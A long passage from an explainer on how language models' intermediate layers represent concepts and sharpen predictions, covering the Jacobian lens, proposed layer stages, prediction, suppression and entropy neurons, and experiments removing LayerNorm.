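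Suppose a state has two entries and W_U scores "basketball" by the second one. A middle layer stores the concept as (1, 0), and the later layers, on average, add three times the first entry to the second. The logit lens gives "basketball" a score of 0. The average Jacobian turns (1, 0) into (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens gives the word a score of 3 before normalisation.

Unlike the tuned lens, the Jacobian lens isn't trained to match the output, so it isn't optimized to predict the next token. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, its KL divergence to the output is higher than even the logit lens's through most of the network. One likely reason is that its formula has no constant term, so it leaves out any vector that the later layers add regardless of the input.

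Gurnee and colleagues also tested both lenses on six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six. It is better at finding concepts but worse at predicting the next token, as we would expect if the middle layers hold much besides a next-token prediction.

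### Noise, then concepts, then the next token

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to 25 evenly spaced layers of Sonnet 4.5, numbered by percentage depth. They distinguished three ranges of layers, with boundaries at about 38% and 92% depth.

| Depth | Top tokens of the Jacobian lens | Match with the model's next token | Distribution of the logits | Same top token at nearby positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
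| 0–38% | Mostly noise | Near zero for most of the range | Close to normal | Hardly more than chance |
| 38–92% | Concepts related to the task | Rises slowly | A few tokens far above the rest | Most often |
| 92–100% | The next token | Rises steeply | Less extreme outliers | Falls back towards chance |

In one example, the prompt is "Count to five and introspect deeply," and the model outputs only the count to five. In the middle layers, the lens shows "halfway" and "done" as the count progresses, although neither word appears in the prompt or the output. "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" also rank near the top. In the final few layers, the next token replaces these words.

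The gap between content and prediction is especially clear in another example, where the next token is easy to predict because the model can copy it from the prompt. The model copies a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall" while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the middle layers show "fruit", "thinking" and "imagery", and "orange" is the top token over a range of layers. Only the final layers show "edly", the rest of the word, so early-exit predictions from most of the layers would miss it.

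The middle layers also hold intermediate results. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. The lens ranks 21 first at about 71% depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. A system that stopped at 71% would probably output 21, which is a correct intermediate result but the wrong answer.

In the first third of the network, the logits look much like the draws from a normal distribution that we used earlier to model a state unrelated to any particular token. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether these layers hold no concepts that the model could express in words, or hold such concepts but the lens can't decode them.

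They did find a change at the same depth without using the lens. They blended the embeddings of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", then measured how close the model's internal state was to that of each country. In the early layers, the state changed roughly in proportion to the blend. From about 38% depth, it was usually close to one country or the other. So the model does change at that depth, but this doesn't tell us whether the earlier layers contain other concepts that the lens misses.

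### Do later layers use these concepts?

A readout can find information that the model never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues changed the concepts to see whether the output changed. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the lens and the model answers 8. When they swapped the state's components along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", left the rest of the state unchanged, and ran the remaining layers, the model answered 6.

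On 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the top answer as intended 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These swaps took effect at layers about 17% earlier than swaps of the answers did, so it seems unlikely that they worked only because the vector for "spider" contains some of the vector for "8".

Another swap shows that the model stores content for a later position. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens already shows "fight" at the start of the next line, before the model writes the line and ends it with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it.

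To check whether any representation of a concept would work equally well, the researchers derived concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they averaged states over prompts about it and subtracted the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which is a sum of a few lens vectors, and a remainder.

| Swap succeeded | Lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder |
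|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item from a category (new item in the top five) | 88% | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a two-step question (new answer ranked first) | 60% | 61% | 28% |

The J-space part produces most of the effect but accounts for only 6–7% of the variance of the vectors in the first experiment and 10–15% in the second. When the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-space part in later layers, the remainder's success rate on two-step questions fell from 28% to 6%.

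They also removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position, except those for tokens the model was about to output. When they did this across the widest band of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but scores on MMLU and sentiment classification hardly changed. Most ordinary next-token predictions also stayed the same.

The last result suggests that the model predicts much ordinary text without these concepts, which matters for early exit. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space part while the model processed a Spanish passage, its example of a famous author who wrote in the passage's language changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The information that keeps the text in Spanish must therefore lie largely outside the J-space part, where Gurnee and colleagues mostly find grammatical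 and bookkeeping features. A middle layer holds both kinds of content, and neither has to be in the form of next-token scores.

### Why a state full of concepts can look flat

A state that holds concepts instead of the next token should give a wrong prediction, but it is less obvious that it should give a flat one. Even if all the probability were split equally among 25 concepts, the entropy would be only 3.2 nats.

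The prediction can be much flatter if each concept takes up only a small part of the state. In the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, about 25 lens vectors are typically active at once, and together explain no more than 10% of the variance. Suppose a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B stored 25 concepts along perpendicular rows of W_U, so that the output step could decode them without translation. As before, we give each row a length of 2 and the other logits a standard deviation of 2. If the concepts share 10% of the state's squared length equally, the cosine between the state and each row is √(0.10 / 25), or 0.063, and each concept has a logit of about 8.1.

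The 25 concepts together then get about 26% of the probability, or about 1% each, and the entropy is about 7.6 nats out of a possible 10.4. If ten concepts shared the same 10% of the squared length instead, they would get 94% of the probability and the entropy would be 2.9 nats.

A prediction can therefore be flat even when the output step reads the state correctly, because the state holds many things at once. The figures are only illustrative, since they combine measurements from Claude with the dimensions of Llama, and real concept vectors overlap. Decoding only the J-space part of each state would test this explanation directly. If the other content causes the flatness, the prediction should become much sharper.

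### What single tokens and averages leave out

The lens has one vector per token, so it can show only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer expressions. Nanda's team found that in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese phrases, the lens shows single tokens meaning "what does this mean" on ambiguous sentences. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same concept without the lens being able to show it.

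Averaging is a more serious limitation. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the individual ones, and show large differences in four open models. For a direction v of length one, they split the strength of the lens's response into three factors:

|J_ℓ v| = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here a is the average size of a direction's effect on later final states, ρ_τ measures how well the effects agree across later positions, and ρ_c measures how well they agree across contexts. Both agreement factors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a direction moves the final state by two units one way in half of all contexts and by two units the opposite way in the rest. Then a is 2 but ρ_c is 0, so the lens shows nothing even though the direction affects the final state in every context.

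The lens therefore favours lasting content, such as the topic of a document, over content that changes from one position to the next, such as the type of the current word. Ostrow and colleagues confirmed the predicted biases only in small transformers trained on artificial sequences. But if they also hold in Claude, the lens exaggerates how much of the middle layers consists of lasting, abstract concepts. These concepts can't all be artifacts of the lens, because the logit lens, which doesn't average, also finds many of them in the later middle layers.

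Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the lens as an approximate prediction of the average present and future final state. If the hidden states followed a normal distribution, the average Jacobian would equal the matrix from the best linear prediction,

J_ℓ = Cov(y, h_ℓ) Cov(h_ℓ)⁻¹

where y is that average final state. Ostrow and colleagues object that hidden states are far from normal, partly because of massive activations. Yan and colleagues do include an error term for this, and another for the nonlinearity of the later layers. In Qwen3-8B, both errors are largest in the early layers, which supports the view that some of the early noise comes from the lens and not from the model.

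They also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the average. Using only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the number of layer-and-position combinations with a required concept in the top ten from 18.7 to 22.1, averaged over six tasks. The J++-lens, a later version by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, averages separately over eight clusters of similar states and then weights the results. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) used both lenses to find hidden behaviours in altered models, and the J++-lens ranked the relevant word higher in 11 of 12 settings. Both results suggest that a plain average over all positions loses information.

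It is less clear how much of what the lens finds is meant for later positions. Nanda attributes most of its advantage over the logit lens to including future tokens, because versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens in Anthropic's tests. But on Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that a current-position version kept most of the concept recall, scoring 17.1 compared with 18.7 for the full lens, while a version that excluded the current position scored 15.0. They did not run the logit lens on the same measure, so we can't tell how much of the advantage over it remained.

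### Does the pattern hold in other models?

Nanda's team tried to replicate the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. The multilingual and spelling-error tests worked, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. That leaves open the explanation that Gurnee and colleagues ruled out for Claude, although Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. The layers also divided less cleanly, into four or five overlapping bands.

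*Silent Dissent* (2026) studied whether models keep representing their original premise after other agents persuade them to change their answer. In two Qwen models, the Jacobian lens detects the premise many layers before the logit lens does. In Gemma, both lenses detect it only near the output, and Llama falls in between. Gemma's middle layers may hold less of this content, or hold it in a form that neither lens can decode.

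Important content can also lie entirely outside what the lens shows. In one experiment in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), swapping the J-space part left the model's acceptance rate at 45–47%, about where it started, while swapping the remainder reduced the rate to zero. This held whether the J-space part consisted of 5 lens vectors or 200.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the workspace in global workspace theory, a neuroscience theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes. Erik Hoel, in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), argues that this comparison amounts to little more than saying that the model can report the information, since the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. He adds that an outside analysis of open models,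 though not an exact replication, did not find three sharply separated ranges. Gurnee and colleagues call their choice of the late boundary "somewhat post-hoc" and say that the transitions are more gradual in some models.

Nanda takes no position on the workspace comparison but accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate results. Only the working memory matters for early-exit predictions. The swaps are good evidence that Claude has one, but the evidence that it starts and ends sharply is much weaker.

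### Text embeddings from middle layers

Other researchers have tested middle layers without decoding them into tokens. They combine a text's hidden states into a single vector, called an embedding, and use it to classify or compare texts. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Layer by Layer* for several types of model on 32 tasks. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the training objective.

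Part of this advantage may come from choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) found that the best layer beat the last by 3.0 percentage points on average over 383 evaluations of encoder models, which mostly use context on both sides of a token. A rule that chose the layer without using labels gained only 1.2 points. The best layer also depends on how the researcher forms the embedding. It was early in 61% of the runs that averaged the states of all tokens, but late in 67% of those that used a special summary token.

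*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on most tasks rises towards the middle layers, dips, and recovers near the top. The best scores usually come from the last few layers, though not always the very last. Middle layers can still be useful for judging a text's meaning, even when they predict its next token poorly.

### The right concept in the wrong language

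In multilingual models, a middle layer can represent the right concept and still favour the wrong token. Wendler and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2 in 2024 and found a shared concept stage that was closer to English than to other languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) also finds mostly English tokens in Llama 2's middle-to-upper layers, even when the input is Chinese. In BLOOM, the same layers give tokens in a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. In both models, the languages that appear depend little on the input language, which suggests that the shared stage need not be English. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) finds that the stage is largely English-centred, but that models differ and some words don't pass through English.

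Nanda points out a possible bias in such readouts. If English tokens have longer rows in W_U, their logits vary more, so they will reach the top of the list more often even if the state favours no language. An experiment on Claude gives stronger evidence. When Gurnee and colleagues asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the vectors for these English words with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long". The English vectors therefore helped produce the Chinese answer, but an early-exit prediction that ranked "big" first would still count as wrong.

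## How do the last layers sharpen the prediction, and when do they blunt it?

Entropy falls mostly in the later layers, where the model turns information from the middle layers into scores for the next token. Some late components raise or lower the logits of particular tokens. Others shrink all the logits together, which makes the prediction less confident but hardly changes the answer.

### Four proposed stages

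Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that language models work in four stages from the first layer to the last. The 2025 NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, keeps the proposal.

The idea came from experiments in which Lad and colleagues removed a single layer from a model or swapped two neighbouring layers. The four GPT-2 and four Pythia models they tested kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. Changes at either end of the model did the most harm, and changes to the middle layers did little. Lad and colleagues then measured attention, neurons and logit lens predictions in 16 models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

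| Stage | Proposed work | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins pieces of words and names into units | Attention mostly to nearby tokens; removing or moving the first layer ruins the output |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meaning from the context | A classifier reading the states is best at telling a word's senses apart; entropy stays high |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns these features into candidate next tokens | Entropy and KL divergence to the output fall from about the midpoint; prediction neurons become common |
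| Residual sharpening | Removes leftover features and narrows the distribution | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs get longer; entropy falls further |

The second column is an interpretation of the measurements in the third. Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis. They add that the boundaries are approximate, one layer can belong to several stages, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

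Swapping the last two layers mostly preserved the predictions of GPT-2 models but produced high-entropy output in some of the Pythia models. Pythia's last layer may do the sharpening, but it also puts the state into the form that W_U fits. When another layer runs last, the output may therefore be flat because W_U no longer fits the state. Removing the first layer also gives high-entropy output, so flatness is a common result of damage and is weak evidence of what the damaged layer does.

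Looped models, which run the same block of layers several times, offer another way to test the stages. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo et al., 2026) found that each pass through the block often resembles the whole depth of an ordinary model. But in models that developers converted from ordinary ones, the loop repeats only the middle stages, and the layers after the loop handle the final stage. In those models, the final stage seems to happen in the layers next to the output, however many steps come before them. The comparison relies largely on attention patterns, and one looped model, Huginn, matched no ordinary model.

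### Prediction and suppression neurons

An MLP contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the current state, its activation, and adds a fixed vector w_out to the residual stream, multiplied by that number. The product

W_U w_out

is a list of V numbers, one for each token. If the divisor in the final normalisation stays fixed, they give the amount by which each logit changes per unit of activation.

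Lad and colleagues classify neurons by the shape of this list. High kurtosis means that a few tokens have values far from the rest. The skew is positive if those values are high, as in a prediction neuron, and negative if they are low, as in a suppression neuron. Suppose a neuron's values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for 50 tokens out of 50,000 that have a value of +10. The kurtosis is then about 10.7, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, and the skew is +0.84. This neuron strongly promotes 50 tokens and barely affects the others. If those 50 values are −10 instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes −0.84.

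Prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint of the network, and their density peaks at roughly 85% of its depth. The KL divergence between the intermediate prediction and the final output falls fastest where prediction neurons are becoming more common. In about the last 10% of the layers, they give way to suppression neurons, but the prediction continues to approach the output, in some models faster than before.

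The density of prediction and suppression neurons varies a lot between model families. In Microsoft's most capable Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons. These densities are 5–8 times those in GPT-2 and 3–7 times those in Pythia. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than its successors, and its KL divergence also falls less steeply. This fits the hypothesis, but the Phi models also differ in their training.

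The classification is less reliable for Llama and Qwen. In GPT-2 and Pythia, activations are never far below zero, so we can tell from the sign of the skew whether a neuron raises or lowers the logits of its tokens. Llama and Qwen use gated MLPs, where the activation is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative. A "prediction neuron" in these models lowers the logits of its tokens whenever its activation is negative.

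Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering the logits of competing tokens raises a token's probability as effectively as raising its own logit. If a token has 30% of the probability and a few others share the rest, lowering the others' logits by 3 gives the token 90%. But completely removing 500 tokens from a uniform distribution over 50,257 lowers the entropy by only 0.01 nats. Since each suppression neuron strongly affects only a limited set of tokens, these neurons can sharpen a prediction that other components have already narrowed but have little effect on a flat one. This may be why they are most common after the prediction neurons have acted.

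Lad and colleagues tested whether late layers sharpen predictions by running a block of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model consistently lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. This is causal evidence for sharpening, but it doesn't show that suppression neurons are responsible, because the repeated layers also contain attention and other kinds of neurons. Switching off only the suppression neurons would be a more direct test of their role.

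Another experiment used classifiers on neuron activations in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model. These neurons therefore carry information about the next token, and more of it together than alone, as the term "ensembling" suggests. But a classifier may combine their activations differently than the model does.

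### What happens when a model skips a layer

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested which computations depend on each layer. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school mathematics problems from a dataset called GSM8K, skipped one layer at a time, and measured how much the contribution of each later layer changed:

‖u_ℓ − ū_ℓ‖ / ‖u_ℓ‖

Here u_ℓ is what layer ℓ normally adds to the residual stream, and ū_ℓ is what it adds after the skip.

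Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what the later layers computed a lot. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less but affected the output about as strongly. The layers in the second half therefore matter for the prediction but depend little on one another.

Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect at later positions. Except for a few near the top, layers in the second half had hardly any effect on those later positions. Some decline with depth is unavoidable, because a layer's output can reach later positions only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But the architecture alone can't explain a drop at the middle, since Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and layer 41 still has 39 above it.

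Other measurements change at about the same depth. The KL divergence between the logit lens prediction and the model's final output starts to fall, and the overlap between their top five tokens starts to rise. Through much of the first half, each layer's output points partly against the current state, so it removes some of the state's content. From the middle onwards, it points along the state and strengthens existing content. At the midpoint, layer outputs also become shorter relative to the state, and they grow again only in the last few layers.

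Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the distribution for the current token, using information already in the state. This refinement must change more than confidence, because if the later layers only scaled all the logits up by the same factor, the top five tokens would stay the same and their overlap with the final top five would not rise.

The conclusion seems to conflict with the arithmetic example from Claude Opus 4.5, where the Jacobian lens shows one intermediate result at 71% depth and the next at 79%. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of such late steps in Llama 3.1 8B. When they replaced the state of a token in an arithmetic question with an average state, the output changed if they did so in the first half of the network, but hardly at all later. However, this only tests whether the answer still depends on that token's position. By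 the midpoint, the model may have copied the numbers to the last position and still need to combine them there. Claude may also work differently from a much smaller Llama.

Layer-by-layer measurements can also exaggerate a prediction's progress if they are taken after one layer raises a token's logit and before the next cancels most of the rise. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that neighbouring layers systematically counteract each other's contributions in five of seven open models.

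### How deep the refinement starts

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, put numbers on this transition in Qwen 2.5 models. They define effective depth as the point where a model changes from building features to refining its prediction, and they locate it in three ways. The first is where layer outputs stop opposing the state and start to strengthen it. The other two use the logit lens: the layer where the KL divergence to the output drops below half its maximum, and the layer where the top-five overlap first exceeds 0.3. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, the transition comes at these fractions of the total depth:

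| Model | Layers | Outputs strengthen the state | KL divergence halves | Top-five overlap exceeds 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that the fractions change little. Larger models use more layers for each part of the work, in roughly the same proportions. Models trained to write out long chains of reasoning didn't have a greater effective depth, and neither did models working on contest mathematics instead of everyday common-sense questions.

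The gap between the columns is more relevant to early-exit predictions. In the 32-billion-parameter model, layers start to strengthen the state about 14 layers before the top-five overlap exceeds 0.3. An overlap of 0.3 means that, on average, only one or two of the logit lens's top five tokens are among the model's final top five. So in those layers, either the model is still selecting its candidates or it already represents them in a form the logit lens decodes incorrectly. "Refining" is a misleading word for the first case. Running a tuned lens on the same layers would help distinguish the two cases.

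The logit lens measures are also unstable, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the KL divergence falls to half its maximum by layer 1 on GSM8K, but only at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks. One unusually high value at the very first layer could explain the early drop on GSM8K, because it would raise the maximum.

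*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds a late transition. In the first of its three phases, the logit lens ranks the model's final prediction first only about 1% of the time. This rises to 30–50% in the last phase, where MLPs contribute the most. A different readout recovers the final prediction earlier, but along with several competitors. In the first phase, this readout ranks the final prediction in the top five 1.74–1.87 times as often as it ranks it first. The ratio falls to 1.2–1.5 in the last phase, so the late layers seem to choose between candidates as well as make them readable with the logit lens.

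### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 have very long output vectors but barely change the logits relative to one another. Training penalises large weights, so these weights probably do something useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains what these entropy neurons do.

GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, but about a dozen directions in it have almost no direct effect on the logits, because W_U maps them to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. This makes the residual vector longer, so the final normalisation divides it by a larger number and all the logits shrink. *INTRYGUE* (2026), a paper on estimating uncertainty, compares the effect to raising the softmax temperature, which divides the logits by a larger number to make the output more varied.

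Stolfo and colleagues measure how much of a neuron's output goes into the weak directions with

ρ = ‖V_0ᵀ w_out‖ / ‖w_out‖

where the columns of V_0 are the directions that W_U responds to least: 12 of them for GPT-2 Small and 40 of 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. A neuron with ρ close to 1 writes almost nothing that the unembedding matrix can turn into logits.

In the earlier example with four cities, "Paris" has a logit of 3 and the others have 0. Suppose the final state has length 10, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 7.5 that W_U maps to zero. The new length is √(10² + 7.5²), or 12.5, so the logits shrink by a factor of 1.25.

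| | Logit of Paris | Probability of Paris | Entropy (nats) | Loss if Paris is right | Loss if London is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron off | 3.0 | 0.870 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 3.14 |
| Neuron on | 2.4 | 0.786 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 2.64 |
| Neuron on, divisor held fixed | 3.0 | 0.870 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 3.14 |

The neuron never changes the top token. It raises the loss by 0.10 nats when "Paris" is right and lowers it by 0.50 nats when "Paris" is wrong, so it reduces the average loss if "Paris" is wrong more than about 17% of the time.

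The last row corresponds to the test that Stolfo and colleagues used. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, which is the neuron's total effect. They then repeated this with the divisor in the final normalisation held at its original value. This gives the direct effect, which excludes any influence through the length of the state. In the example, switching the neuron off has a total effect of 0.10 nats when "Paris" is right, and a direct effect of zero.

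One study compared six entropy neurons with 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens of web text. For the random neurons, the total and direct effects did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. Further tests found similar neurons in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

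Methods that split the final logits into a sum of contributions usually treat the divisor as fixed, so they miss this effect. Fixing the divisor causes errors for attention heads as well as entropy neurons. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found that, for attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the average error was 49% of the true effect.

### When entropy neurons become active

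Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons, makes predictions less confident. When the model wrongly predicts "otherapy" after "Mes" with high confidence, for example, the neuron activates and limits the loss. It slightly increases the loss on tokens the model predicts correctly.

The effect is particularly large on repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100 tokens of ordinary text and appended an exact copy. During the copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy both fell sharply, because attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence and predict the token that followed it. The activation of neuron 2378 also changed substantially. Capping it at its average over the first 100 tokens lowered the output entropy by up to a further 70%, so this neuron had been making the model much less confident in its copying. Doing the same to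 two other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, so they had not been flattening the prediction here.

Disabling the three strongest induction heads brought neuron 2378's activation back close to its earlier level, so the heads that make the model confident also activate the neuron that limits its confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) considers whether entropy neurons regulate how much a model copies from its context, but *INTRYGUE* notes that the original evidence covers only exact repetition, either artificial or in short natural phrases. That evidence does not show whether the same neurons respond when a model has to reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in training.

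Post-training doesn't seem to replace these neurons. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that base models and their post-trained versions have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights, and concludes that these neurons can't explain the difference in confidence between the two. That conclusion is too strong, because the comparison covers only the weights. Post-training could make the same neurons activate more or less often, which would change the model's confidence without changing the neurons' output vectors.

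### Token frequency neurons

Shrinking all the logits moves a prediction towards giving every token the same probability. A better default for an uncertain model is to give each token a probability proportional to its frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found last-layer neurons that move the prediction towards or away from this distribution, and called them token frequency neurons.

To identify them, they computed a direction in logit space from the token counts in Pythia's public training data. The entry for token v is

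ln p_freq(v) − the average of ln p_freq over all tokens

They then compared each neuron's total effect on the loss with its effect when the logits could not change along this direction. If most of the effect disappeared, the neuron worked by adjusting token frequencies. The test for entropy neurons is similar, but it holds the normalisation's divisor fixed instead of the frequency direction.

One of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, moves the prediction towards token frequencies and raises its entropy. Unexpectedly, it does this by lowering the logits of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens even more often than they occur. The bias towards common tokens seen with the tuned lens in early layers may therefore persist, in a weaker form, until the last layer corrects it.

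### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons work through LayerNorm's divisor, the standard deviation, then permanently replacing it with a constant should disable them. Baroni and colleagues did this in all four sizes of GPT-2, one normalisation step at a time, training the model briefly after each replacement so that it could adapt. The loss rose only slightly for most of the models.

Replacing the activation of any of the three strongest entropy neurons with its average increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. This confirms the mechanism well, because that version still had the neurons and their weights and lacked only the route through the normalisation.

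The model also became more confident. The average entropy of its output fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened. We can't attribute the whole drop in entropy to the entropy neurons. Baroni and colleagues think other causes must contribute, because attention and MLP blocks now receive inputs of more variable size. They also don't report the entropy of their control model, which had the same extra training but kept LayerNorm. In that control, the entropy neurons had already lost some of their effect.

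The result was more extreme for GPT-2 XL, where the version without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 nats on text from the Pile, a collection that includes web pages and code, compared with 2.4 for the original. The median loss was only 1.1, so a small number of extremely confident mistakes raised the average. Because the divisor is fixed, an unusually long state produces unusually large logits.

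### When late layers suppress the right answer

Suppressing a token can correct an error or cause one. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a useful case in three Pythia models. The prompts mention two names, one of them twice, and the right continuation is the name that appears only once. In each model, the attention head that helps most attends to the second occurrence of the repeated name and lowers that name's logit. These heads lie between half and about three quarters of the way up the network, so suppression isn't limited to the last layers.

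In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) argue that late layers can also suppress a correct answer. They tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered 1, while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

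Yet the hidden states contained information about the count. Datta and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the states at the last token of the word, and it found the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even on questions the model got wrong. They then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to measure the gap in probability between the model's answer and the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads in the last layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, the last MLP by 8 and the second-to-last MLP by 4. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP produced nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points.

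The gap between the wrong answer and the right one can widen through ordinary sharpening of an existing wrong preference, without any suppression of the right answer. Suppose that before the last layer, the wrong answer has a probability of 0.2% and the right one has 0.1%, with the rest spread over other tokens. If the last layer raises these to 60% and 30%, the gap grows from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, but the right answer is now 300 times as likely as before and still half as likely as the wrong one. Selecting only cases where the model answers wrongly also guarantees that the gap favours the wrong token by the end.

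Activation patching gives somewhat better evidence, because Datta and colleagues measured its effect in logits. They replaced the output of individual attention heads with that from a prompt the model handled correctly. For most heads this helped slightly or made no difference, but for one head in Qwen2.5-3B it reduced the preference for the right answer, so that head seems to work against the correct count. They place the head in the final layer, although its label refers to layer 32 of a 36-layer model.

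The classifier learned from thousands of labelled words, so it may have worked out the count from information about letters that the model never combined into an answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the classifier was less accurate at the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, than at the last token of the word. The model may therefore fail partly because the count doesn't reach the end of the prompt. The results support the claim that the models contain enough information to count letters, and suggest that some late components make the answer worse. They don't establish that the models had computed the right answer before those components changed it.

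The same caution applies to ordinary text, where the tuned lens sometimes ranks the right token first at an earlier layer but not at the last one. Some of these early successes must be lucky guesses, since a lens that often predicts "the" will often be right without using the context. To measure how often late layers override a real answer, we would need to count only the cases where the early prediction depended on the context.

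### The balance between sharpening and blunting

Late layers can sharpen or flatten the prediction, but in most models they sharpen it far more than they flatten it. Disabling the divisor in GPT-2 Medium lowered the output entropy by about 0.3 nats, and part of that drop came from other effects. A uniform prediction over the model's vocabulary has an entropy of 10.8 nats and the final prediction averages under 3, so the flattening through the divisor is small compared with the total fall.

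Tokens differ widely from this average, because entropy neurons matter most where the model would otherwise be very confident. On repeated text, a single neuron in the last layer accounted for most of the remaining entropy. An early-exit prediction taken just before that layer lacks this correction, so we expect it to be sharper than the final output in some of these cases. A system that stops as soon as a prediction looks confident would be most likely to stop on such tokens.

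## Why does training leave intermediate layers this way, and can it be changed?

Standard training scores a model only on its final distribution, so almost nothing in training pushes earlier layers to produce states that can be decoded into useful predictions. Scoring the earlier layers' predictions as well improves them a great deal. The full model then performs about as well as before, though in some cases it loses several points on benchmarks.

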